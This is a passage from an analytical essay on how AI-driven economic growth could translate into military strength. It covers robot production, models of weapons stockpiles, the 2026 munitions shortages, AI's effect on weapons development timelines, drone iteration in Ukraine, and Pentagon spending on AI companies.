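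Few of these robots work in factories. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year: about 34% went into entertainment, 27% into research or collecting data to train other robots, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses together at more than 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots that greet visitors in shops and theme parks. In December, Counterpoint's analyst still described factory and warehouse projects as trials. Humanoids don't yet do much of the work of making humanoids, so the robot-building loop has barely begun.

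### Objections that would delay the doubling

Binder's tables describe how American factories worked in 2017. He considers them a cautious guide to automated factories because companies designed the 2017 factories around people and their wages. An automated plant wouldn't need offices, canteens or car parks, and it could use simpler equipment with more labour. He estimates that an automated economy could double in four to eight months using current or past manufacturing methods.

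However, an average can hide a bottleneck. The table groups many products under one heading, so output of "machinery" could appear to double while the few companies that make the most advanced chipmaking tools fell behind. Companies can partly make up for slow suppliers by ordering earlier. If a mine takes three years to open and output doubles every year, they would have to start enough mines today to supply an economy eight times as large. They would have to commit the money before knowing whether the boom would last.

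The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it needs. This is reasonable for the world as a whole, which has no outside suppliers, but much less so for one country. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count. If the United States were cut off from those companies, it would first have to build its own supply chain, including the gearboxes.

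In the transition model, an ideal planner with perfect foresight directs every investment. Real companies would build too much of some things and too little of others. Binder replies that automated factories would be so profitable that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. High prices would move resources toward where they are needed, but companies would respond to a shortage later than a planner who foresaw it. The estimate of four to five years for electricity is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast.

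Permits can slow growth a great deal without stopping it. In the economy of steel and machines, if every new machine had to wait two years for permission to start, growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.28 a year and the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.5. A five-year wait, about as long as the median American power plant waits for a grid connection, would raise the doubling time to 3.9 years. The four-year wait for a gas turbine is different because most of it is time spent behind other customers, so it shrinks as turbine factories expand.

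There is enough land for the first few doublings of industry. Solar panels on about 0.3% of the world's land could supply as much energy as the world uses now. Any shortage of sites during those doublings would mostly come from the difficulty of getting neighbours and governments to approve projects near industry.

### Objections that would defeat it

The doubling would happen only if robots could do every essential part of physical production. Binder's main reply to doubts about this is that people have controlled machines remotely for decades. They have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery and build structures underwater. Amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. This suggests that adequate hardware already exists for many jobs and that robots mainly lack good control, which AI could provide.

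Surgical robots are weaker evidence about reliability, because they work for a few hours with technicians nearby, whereas Binder's robots run almost without a break and repair one another. Galbot's robots in Chinese shops and pharmacies have to work at all hours, which IT之家 notes exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. When a robot breaks down, the machinery around it stops too. If breakdowns left every machine in the two-good economy idle half the time, growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.23 a year. Growth would stop altogether only if reliability were much worse than that, which it may be for early robots.

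Growth would continue for a while even if a few tasks still required people. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose work had been automated could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold, a little more than four doublings, before it ran short of workers. The argument assumes that people can retrain for the remaining task, which would be difficult for work such as repairing high-voltage equipment. It also assumes that engineers would have automated the task by the time workers ran short. If they never did, growth would slow again to a pace set by the number of people.

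Governments could also ban the robots. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because the profits would be enormous and a country that permitted robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that didn't. If economies doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times the output. But the robots need advanced chips to run, which only a few places can make at present. While that remains true, an agreement among those places could hold back everyone else. The agreement would become harder to enforce as more countries learned to make the chips, or as robots came to need less computing power.

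In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast. Vasco Grilo, who shared the interview on an online forum, commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Binder concedes much of this. He writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His calculation is strongest against the claim that shortages of materials or the time it takes to build factories would keep growth to a few per cent a year even if machines could do all the work.

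## How economic growth turns into military strength

A country that grows richer can raise its military budget within a year. Converting its factories to make weapons takes longer, and building up a large arsenal and enough trained people to use it takes longer still. If war breaks out, the country fights at first with the weapons and people it already has. Its factories matter more if the war lasts for years.

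### A model of the weapons stock

Let Y stand for yearly output and W for the value of the weapons and training a country has accumulated. Then

W′ = sY − dW

where s is the share of output that the government spends on its forces, and d is the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Suppose that s is 3.5%, roughly the American figure, and d is 7%. Real budgets also pay for wages and fuel, but this doesn't affect the comparisons below if the proportions stay the same.

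When output grows at a steady rate g, the stock settles at s/(g + d) times yearly output. At 2% growth, that is 39% of a year's output. New purchases then equal 9% of the stock each year, of which 7% replaces what wears out and 2% makes the stock grow as fast as the economy.

Now let growth jump to 20% a year. (All the growth and wear rates here are continuous.) After five years, output is e^(0.2 × 5), or 2.7 times its starting level. The stock is

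W(5)/W(0) = e^(−0.35) + (0.09/0.27) × (e^1 − e^(−0.35)) = 0.70 + 0.67 = 1.4 after rounding

The first term is the old stock that remains, and the second is the surviving equipment from five years of purchases. The budget grows as fast as output, but annual purchases start at only 9% of the stock, and the largest budgets come at the end. The table compares this with other cases.

| Change at the start | Output after five years | Weapons stock after five years |
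|---|---|---|
| None: growth stays at 2% | 1.11 times | 1.11 times |
| Growth jumps to 20% | 2.72 | 1.38 |
| Growth jumps, but weapons arrive three years after the government orders them | 2.72 | 1.14 |
| Budget share doubles to 7%, growth stays at 2% | 1.11 | 1.51 |
| Growth jumps and budget share doubles | 2.72 | 2.05 |
| Growth jumps and budget share triples to 10.5% | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Growth jumps, and wear is 50% a year instead of 7% | 2.72 | 2.04 |

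Over five years, a government that doubles its military budget share gains more weapons than one whose economy starts growing ten times as fast, at 20% a year. The faster-growing economy pulls ahead only in the seventh year. If its growth stays at 20%, its weapons stock eventually grows at that rate too, but remains about five and a half years behind output.

The last row describes an arsenal of cheap drones that lose their value quickly. A country has to keep replacing them, so the arsenal's strength follows the economy much more closely than a warship fleet's would.

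### How much output a country can spare

The model treats every dollar of output as equally available for weapons, but a poor country needs most of its output to feed its people. *Bread Before Guns or Butter* (Anders, Markowitz and Fariss, 2020) separates subsistence from the output that a state could spend on arms. Suppose two countries each produce $2 trillion a year, subsistence costs $1,000 a person, and one country has a billion people and the other 100 million. The larger country can spare $1 trillion and the smaller one $1.9 trillion. If output in both rises 2.7 times, the larger country's surplus rises 4.4 times, because the cost of subsistence stays the same. Rapid growth would thus strengthen a poor, populous country by more than the growth in its output suggests.

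In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley goes further and subtracts a country's other liabilities from its assets. He approximates this by multiplying total output by output per person. If two countries have equal output but one has a quarter of the other's population, the less populous one scores four times as high. This helps explain how Britain defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–42), when China's economy was several times larger. In his 2018 book *Unrivaled*, Beckley applied the idea to the present and concluded that the United States would remain the only superpower for decades. He argued that China's total output does not reflect its inefficient companies or the cost of policing and caring for a fifth of humanity.

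H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* collects replies from other scholars. Mauro Gilli broadly agrees and thinks Beckley understates the American lead, because he leaves out advantages that are hard to count, such as reliable courts and a culture that tolerates rule-breakers. Emma Ashford welcomes the attention to costs but doubts that any single number can measure power. The share of output a country spends on defence, for example, indicates little about what its forces can do. She also thinks Beckley's evidence doesn't fully support his advice, because if China's neighbours can already block it without help, as he finds, the case for an American policy of containing China is weaker.

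AI would make Beckley's shortcut, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, less reliable in the short term. If automation doubled a country's output while its population stayed the same, its score would quadruple, even though its stock of weapons would have barely changed. Over the longer term, a higher score may still indicate greater military strength. Binder argues that a small state with fully automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous state without such industry, since it would need no workers to build weapons and few soldiers to use them.

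### Converting factories in the 1940s

A government that needs weapons quickly can convert civilian industry to make them. Britain entered the First World War with 154 aircraft and was building 30,000 a year by the end, according to *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021). In the Second World War, the British state paid for "shadow factories" that electrical manufacturers ran to mass-produce aircraft. American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the war, more than Britain and Germany combined.

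Economic growth accounted for only part of the rise in American military production during the Second World War. American energy use, a rough guide to physical output, rose by 46% between 1939 and 1944, while the military's share of output rose from under 2% to around 40%. The government stopped civilian car production in early 1942, and the car companies switched to tanks, engines and bombers. Conversion took time. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 but did not reach its peak rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

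Car plants could switch to making aircraft in the 1940s because an aircraft then needed much the same skills and machine tools as a car. A modern interceptor missile needs a radar seeker and a solid-fuel rocket motor, which few companies can make. A car plant today could more easily switch to making simple drones.

### The munitions shortage of 2026

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran tested how quickly the world's largest economy could replace advanced weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon tells defense execs to submit plans in 3 weeks* (2026) reports the CSIS stock estimates below. The production figures come from CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* (DOD is the Department of Defense). Patriot interceptors shoot down aircraft and missiles, and THAAD interceptors stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes.

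| Interceptor | US stock before the war | US stock, early August 2026 | Yearly production capacity | Planned yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 759–827 | about 600 | 2,000 by 2030 |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 | 96 | 400 |

About five months of conflict reduced the Patriot stockpile by roughly two-thirds. Wear at the model's peacetime rate of 7% a year would have taken about 15 years to cause the same reduction. The estimates are uncertain, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A shrinking weapons stockpile is testing the Pentagon’s sweeping new strategy* (2026) gives a prewar stockpile of 2,200 Patriots, but either figure implies a very large loss.

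Factories making 600 Patriots a year would need about two and a half years to replace the missing ones if the United States kept every one, but allies buy them too. CSIS puts the manufacturing lead time for such advanced weapons at 25 to 51 months. In May, before the later fighting, CSIS estimated that restoring the Patriot and THAAD stocks could take three years or more.

The delay comes from limited production capacity, not a lack of national output. In July the Pentagon awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, about 0.2% of one year's American output, to triple production of Patriot interceptors by 2030. The company designed these interceptors for performance, and the government had never paid for factories that could make them in large numbers. Even with the contract, suppliers need years to expand.

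On 5 August the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave defence companies 21 days to submit plans for faster production. "Years-long development cycles are not acceptable," he wrote. But the Pentagon said the plans would inform its budget for fiscal year 2028, which doesn't begin until October 2027. Some companies have moved sooner with their own money. Capital spending at the listed companies with new production agreements was 31% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Those agreements give companies a reason to build, but only Congress can fund the purchases. Of the Patriot missiles requested for 2027, 92% depended on a spending bill that Congress had not passed.

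Congress was also resisting the White House's request to raise the whole defence budget from about $900 billion to $1.5 trillion. If defence spending stayed a constant share of output, an increase that large would take about 26 years at 2% growth and two and a half years at 20%. Lawmakers could have approved it in a single vote, so over a few years politics affects military spending far more than growth does.

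Cheaper weapons should arrive sooner. The Pentagon expects to receive its first Tomahawk cruise missile 34 months after signing a contract. Anduril, a newer company, signed an agreement for low-cost cruise missiles in May 2026 and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. The Pentagon also wants 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. CSIS found that weapons costing less than $600,000 made up 49% of the guided munitions requested for 2027, and projects more than 70% for 2031.

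These are plans, and most of the new companies have never made weapons in such quantities. Jerry McGinn of CSIS told reporters that mass-producing a weapon is a different task from building one. The founder of CoAspire, a missile start-up, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer that the rush could overwhelm the subcontractors that all the manufacturers share. Cheap missiles also can't do everything that expensive ones can. The Army bought 13,000 interceptor drones at under $10,000 each to stop Iranian attack drones, but programmes to develop low-cost defences against ballistic missiles were still at an early stage.

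### How electricity changed armies

Growth and better technology usually arrive together. Ding and Dafoe studied how armies adopted electricity, which is a general-purpose technology. Most sectors use such a technology, and it keeps improving. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect armies through many small uses as well as a few famous weapons, that much of the benefit comes through civilian factories, and that the largest effects take decades to appear.

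Electricity gave militaries searchlights, telephones, radio and a way to aim and fire all of a ship's guns together. Magazines at the time predicted more dramatic weapons, such as electric rays that would destroy armies, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. A navy officer who did more than almost anyone to promote electrical equipment wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

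Adoption was slow even among the leaders. The first practical dynamos date from the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899. Their share was 55% in 1919, and the main productivity gains came in the 1920s, after companies had redesigned their factories around the motors. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. British warships carried radio by 1900, but the German air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because captains saw that it would let people on land give them orders.

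Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military was inventive. It jammed Japanese radio in 1904, and Japan sent officers to study its electric mines. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported much of its equipment, and the First World War cut off those imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Germany could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

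Russia's general backwardness might explain this gap without any special role for the electrical industry. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few civilian uses, and found that Russia came much closer to matching Britain. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Russian submarines relied on German diesel-electric engines and suffered from the same shortage. It is also a single case, as they acknowledge.

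### Whether AI could spread faster

If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its greatest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe note that the adoption of new technologies may be speeding up in general. At twice electricity's pace, the same effects would come in the early 2030s.

There are good reasons to expect armed forces to adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity. An army had to install generators and wiring before it could use electricity, whereas it can run much AI software on computers and networks it already has. Binder points out that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also compares AI that could do a whole job to newly arrived skilled workers, whom an organisation can employ without redesigning itself. War also speeds adoption. The US Navy completed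 its shift to radio only under the pressure of the First World War, and the interceptor drones that the Army bought in 2026 had already been used in combat in Ukraine.

However, fast adoption by office workers is weak evidence of how quickly armies will adopt AI. Ding and Dafoe count a technology as adopted only when it has spread through many branches and changed how they operate. CSIS notes that commanders need time to trust new weapons, and officers whose authority an AI system would reduce have reason to resist it, as the American captains did with radio. Intelligence analysis, planning and logistics could change within a few years because they consist mostly of information. Effects through civilian industry would take longer because they depend on new factories, as would any that require AI to shorten weapons development and testing.

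Some scholars expect commercial AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies, because anyone can buy it. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to widen. They compare buying an AI system to buying one dynamo, because an army also needs thousands of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each task. If they are right, a country's broad supply of AI engineers matters more than its few star researchers.

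### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the growth model with the 13% threshold, has asked whether the leading country in AI could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. The answer depends on the kind of growth.

If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. A country that produces twice as much as another will still produce twice as much in a century if both grow at 3% a year. A head start increases the ratio, because one country grows quickly while the other waits. If two countries began level in Binder's economy, where output doubles every year, the one that automated two years earlier would gain a fourfold lead, which would stay fourfold once the second country automated too.

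Super-exponential growth widens the gap between two countries' economies even if both follow the same path. If the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead, because 3% growth takes that long to add 50%. If both then accelerate along the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio of its output to its rival's rises. Once the leader's output has doubled every five years for 14 years, it produces seven times as much as its rival. If its output doubles every two years for that long, it produces 128 times as much, which is more than 99% of their combined output.

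This argument treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a trading bloc three times as large and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or alliance would probably need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that point through AI, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar change in the ratio between American output and everyone else's would raise the American share to about 73%. But Britain is a poor guide because it started from about 1% and took four centuries. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so an alliance that restricted trade with its rivals is more plausibly able to outgrow them than the United States alone.

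It would be expensive for a country to cut itself off from trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, so it would have to recreate years of work done elsewhere. A fast-growing leader might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance, though its companies would have strong reasons to resist.

### Imitation, deterrence and early action

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection. A leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy the product, take it apart and copy it. Sometimes a public demonstration is enough to show rivals which approach works. The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because they would have plenty of AI but would need foreign factories, workers and materials. Many of the new robots might therefore be built in Germany or Japan. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable sales across the whole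 economy.

Copying could still be too slow. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, and human engineers elsewhere took the usual months to copy a product, the product would be obsolete before they finished. Copying therefore keeps countries close only if those behind also have capable AI. A six-month delay in AI research could matter a lot during a very rapid software explosion, but much less if factories then took years to build.

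Nuclear weapons limit how much military advantage a country can gain from a larger economy. To deter an attack, a country needs only enough warheads that those left after a first strike could destroy the enemy's cities, and that number doesn't rise with the enemy's output. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market prices, but its nuclear arsenal is at least as large. To turn a lead in output into military dominance, a country would need a way to destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's warheads. The Iran war gives little reason to expect such a defense soon, since the United States used up much of its interceptor stock against a country with no nuclear weapons. Deterrence would not stop the country with the larger economy from gaining economic influence, or from winning smaller wars in which nobody was willing to use nuclear weapons.

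Rivals could also act before the leader had armed itself. They might restrict exports of materials, sabotage data centres or threaten war while they were still strong. The stock model suggests they would have some years to do this. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies and arsenals, then growth in one jumps to 20% a year while the other stays at 2%. After five years the leader produces about 2.5 times as much as its rival but has only a quarter more weapons. If the rival had doubled its budget share at the start, it would have about 9% more weapons than the leader. The leader could prevent this by raising its own share, but that might persuade the rival to act sooner.

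## AI in weapons research and development

A richer country can quickly order more of the weapons it already makes, but a new kind of weapon usually takes about a decade to reach its first users. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest programmes every year. According to its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 major programmes that have reached initial operational capability took an average of 11 years from their formal start. Reaching that stage usually means that some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 programmes are expected to take more than 12 years. The true average will probably be higher, because six programmes, most of them badly delayed, have no new date yet.

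The Pentagon also has a faster route that should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes started on this route with technology that wasn't ready. The project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber began on the fast route and is now scheduled to take a total of 14 years. The F-15EX, an updated version of a 1970s fighter, started with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. This suggests that the initial choice of technology can matter more than how quickly engineers work.

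### What AI can shorten at each stage

A new weapon passes through roughly eight stages, though some of them overlap.

| Stage | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Comparing many possible weapons against many possible threats | Agreeing on what the weapon must do and who will pay |
| Design | Drawings, software, wiring and checks that parts fit together | Choosing between conflicting demands |
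| Simulation | Slow physics calculations, by approximating them | Collecting real measurements to check the results |
| Prototype | Instructions for machine tools | Making and delivering unusual parts |
| Testing | Choosing the most useful tests and analysing the data | Carrying out enough flights, firings or sea trials |
| Certification | Drafting and cross-checking the evidence | Convincing independent reviewers |
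| First production | Work instructions, schedules and inspection | Installing tools, expanding suppliers and training workers |
| Fielding | Training material and maintenance forecasts | Training whole units and stocking spare parts |

Simulation has the most obvious potential, but few programmes are ready to use it fully. GAO asked 48 programmes about digital twins, which are computer models of a whole weapon that update automatically with data from the real one. Only four were developing or planning one that met GAO's standard. Four were testing or planned to test a complete digital prototype, compared with at least 30 for a physical one. Secrecy is part of the problem. Staff on the LRSO, a nuclear-armed cruise missile, told GAO that they had trouble linking their design data because their classified computers are not connected to other networks. The same obstacle applies to an AI model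 that needs those data.

Testing is hard to shorten because confidence depends on the number of trials. To be 95% sure that a weapon fails less than once in 100 uses, engineers need about 300 tests without a failure, since a weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. For a failure rate of one in ten, they need about 30. Simulations can replace some of these tests, but engineers must fire real weapons to check the simulations. US law also bars major programmes from going beyond low-rate production before they complete their initial operational tests.

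AI could also help with more routine work. GAO reports that workers building the Army's hypersonic missile had missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards, which delayed the second battery of missiles by at least six months. Software that compares instructions with drawings might have caught some of these errors.

### A ten-year programme with AI

An illustrative ten-year programme gives a sense of the total saving. Let design take two years, testing three and everything else five. If AI cuts design time by 80% and testing time by 30%, the programme takes

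(2 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.7) + 5 = 0.4 + 2.1 + 5 = 7.5 years

If AI halves the five years that a ten-year weapons program spends on design and testing, the program takes 7.5 years, a speedup of 1.33. By Amdahl's law, even instant design and testing would leave the other five years. Halving those would also save 2.5 years, and managers could achieve part of that by ordering parts with long delivery times earlier or dropping unnecessary requirements.

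The calculation leaves out mistakes that AI might prevent. If engineers find a flaw before they build a prototype, they avoid a repair and another round of tests. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two in November 2025 after years without a final design. Better design tools could help a programme like that far more by preventing mistakes than by saving engineers' time.

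### Why drones change in weeks

Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia work much faster than the average major American programme, which takes 11 years. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, estimated that both countries were developing new drones and defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes Ukrainian development cycles that shrank from years to weeks or even days. In 11 years, engineers could complete 44 three-month cycles or almost 290 two-week ones.

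The comparison unfairly favours drones, because most of these cycles change an existing product. A manufacturer might fit a different antenna or camera, or update the software, without rebuilding its factory. A failed drone costs little and carries no crew, so soldiers can do much of the testing in combat, which no navy could do with a crewed submarine. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russian engineers develop long-range attack drones this way, trying improvised changes in combat, standardising the ones that work and quickly abandoning the rest.

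Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, compares this approach with Western defence programmes, which he says typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. His main example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that costs $30,000–35,000 and destroys itself when it hits a target. When its operators complain about range or communications, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Ruzic thinks other armed forces could copy some of Ukraine's methods, such as placing engineers close to combat units, but doubts they could copy the tolerance for risk that comes from fighting for national survival.

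Software projects can be slow too. OCX, a new system for controlling GPS satellites, is mostly software. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion of spending. GAO had found years earlier that the programme was accumulating unaddressed problems because it didn't take in users' feedback.

### The Pentagon's plans for 2026

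On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven lead projects.

| Project | Stated goal |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology companies find and test new ways of fighting with AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents help to plan campaigns and manage battles |
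| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-based simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Make deterrence more responsive |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over office procedures |

Open Arsenal is the project aimed most directly at faster weapons development, but its goal is plausible only for some products. Programmers might update a jammer within hours of learning about a new enemy radio, but they couldn't deliver a new missile in that time. Ender's Foundry could shorten simulation, and Swarm Forge could bring soldiers into testing earlier. The other projects would affect weapons development mainly by speeding up routine work, which could still be useful because 37 of the programmes GAO surveyed had lost staff.

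Hegseth also wants the armed forces to have new AI models within 30 days of their public release. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive testing, contracting and other rules, but not those set by law, such as the requirement for operational tests before full production. He argues in his memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

The memorandum sets these goals but contains no results. The seven projects were due to give their first demonstrations by early July. They report progress each month to senior officials inside the department, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the projects are working. GAO's audit from the same month still found that average development times were getting longer.

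The Pentagon also requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026. Its roadmap for AI in the defence industry, which Gaskins sets out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defense*, recommends faster contracts, common data standards, more training and domestic production of AI hardware. The roadmap reports that defence suppliers already use AI in their business operations and weapons. Widespread use does not show how much time AI saves, because a supplier that uses it every day may still wait a year for a rocket motor.

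### Nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which develops and maintains American nuclear warheads, also wants to work faster. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) describes a new rapid capabilities programme, a proposed funding increase for fiscal year 2027 and plans to make more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. These are also plans, and any increase in speed may not come from AI.

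AI could do much of the analysis needed to assess nuclear warheads. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so its scientists rely on simulations, non-nuclear experiments and records of past tests. AI can approximate the results of slow simulations and search decades of documents. In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory moved a supercomputer running OpenAI models to a classified network for such research.

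Manufacturing limits the gain from AI. US law calls for the capacity to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, a year by 2030. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) expects to miss that date because it has to build and equip a plant that can handle plutonium safely. Reusing an existing design can avoid some delays. The NNSA finished the first B61-13 bomb in May 2025, less than two years after the government announced it, by drawing heavily on a version already in production.

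Certification may be the worst stage to rush. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, records that auditors can check, and tests of how people use the software before AI enters systems close to nuclear weapons. These checks would use up some of the time AI saves, but without explosive testing, an error in a warhead assessment could go unnoticed for years.

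### What China has shown

China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audits, so claims about its development times are hard to check. The best evidence comes from its army's purchasing documents. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, found that most of the army's requests for AI products had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months. This suggests that the army is buying prototypes and experimenting, but it doesn't show how quickly China can develop a fighter or a warship.

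According to Asia Times, a team at the China Ship Design and Research Center claims that it used AI to design a warship's electrical systems in one day, and that human designers would have needed 300 days. If all of the time saved lay on the critical path of a ten-year programme, the programme would be about 8% shorter, and the shipyard would still have to install the cables.

Secrecy limits Chinese engineers as it does American ones. UDLAP Observatorio Global, a Mexican university's research site, notes that language models largely can't be used in China's classified weapons projects, whose computers are isolated from the internet. Many experiments therefore remain exploratory. Ruzic believes China combines Western technology with Russian speed, but he infers this from exercises, official papers and industrial policy, without direct evidence of how its weapons programmes work. Experts who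 spoke to Desmarais (2026) said the extent of China's military AI is unclear from its public displays of drones and robots.

### Whether better weapons help to build better weapons

Faster development alone does not create a reinforcing loop. Suppose each generation of a weapon is twice as good as the one before. If AI cuts development from ten years to 7.5, quality doubles every 7.5 years. The faster pace lasts, but it doesn't keep increasing, because a better missile doesn't help engineers design the next one.

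Combat data can create a feedback loop. Drones film their missions, and people label the vehicles, soldiers and obstacles in the footage. Developers use these images to train a model that recognises targets, then install it on the next drones, which bring back new footage. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported that Ukraine opened its data to allied countries and companies in March 2026. The collection includes millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models*, and Ukraine keeps adding to it. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* explains that developers send their training code to a secure platform and get back a trained model, but cannot copy the footage.

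This loop has two weak points. Additional data usually improves a model less and less. If it takes ten times as many images to halve a model's errors, a developer who starts with 100,000 images needs a million for the first halving and ten million for the next. Better models also don't necessarily produce more data. Ukraine would fly huge numbers of drones even if its models stopped improving, so a better model adds footage only if it leads commanders to order more missions or lets drones film places they couldn't before.

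Combat data also go out of date. When the enemy changes its camouflage or jamming, old footage becomes less useful, and developers need new data just to maintain performance.

### When countermeasures cancel the gain

An enemy that also speeds up can cancel the gain from faster development. Suppose a new guidance model raises a drone's hit rate from 30% to 60%, and after six weeks the enemy finds a countermeasure that brings it back to 30%. If a new model arrives every 12 weeks, the average hit rate is 45%. If the developer cuts the interval to eight weeks and the enemy still needs six, the average rises to 52.5%. But if both sides halve their original times, each improvement lasts three weeks out of every six, and the average is again 45%, while both sides pay for twice as many updates.

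The Lancet drone fits this pattern fairly well. By mid-2024, Russia claimed that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, and the manufacturer kept improving the drone's range, warhead and video. Ukraine responded with cheap interceptor drones. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* reports that their rapid spread in the first half of 2026 reduced Russia's advantage, especially with slow drones such as the Lancet. Each side also learns from the other's equipment. Russian specialists examined captured Bumblebees, AI-guided drones used by Ukraine, and praised the quality of their components.

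A temporary lead in weapons technology can still have permanent effects. Horowitz, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, credits longer-range drones, greater autonomy and success in the Black Sea with reversing Russia's recent gains. Autonomy helped because jamming the radio link does little to a drone that can steer itself. Russia may develop a countermeasure to that too, but one that arrives three months late won't restore the ships and territory Russia lost in the meantime.

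## How military demand feeds back into AI and the economy

Economic growth can pay for more weapons, and AI can help engineers design them, but these effects form a feedback loop only if military demand in turn affects AI or the economy. In the model with two quantities, b measures this return effect. Military demand makes b positive if it brings AI developers money, research or electricity. If it takes away more engineers and factories than it pays for, b is negative and the loop is balancing.

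### What armed forces pay AI companies

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts to develop AI workflows for national security missions, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 4% of Anthropic's revenue for that year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million in revenue in little more than a day.

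The table compares several measures of military demand with the $131 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at their latest rates. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) gives the figures for federal contracts and worldwide sales.

| Measure of demand | Amount | Compared with $131bn |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of one July 2025 contract | $0.2bn | 0.2% |
| Ceiling of all four contracts | $0.8bn | 0.6% |
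| Value of US federal AI contracts, 2023 | $4.6bn | 4% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal year 2026 | $13.4bn | 10% |
| Estimated AI sales to armed forces worldwide, 2025 | $22bn | 17% |

The larger amounts overstate what AI developers receive, because they include products, such as drones, that come mostly from other companies. A contract's value is also often a ceiling, and the government may pay much less. Federal AI contracts were worth only $355 million in 2022, and the Defense Department accounted for almost all of the increase. Industry forecasts put military AI sales at $101 billion in 2034, with growth of about 18% a year, while OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in one quarter of 2026.

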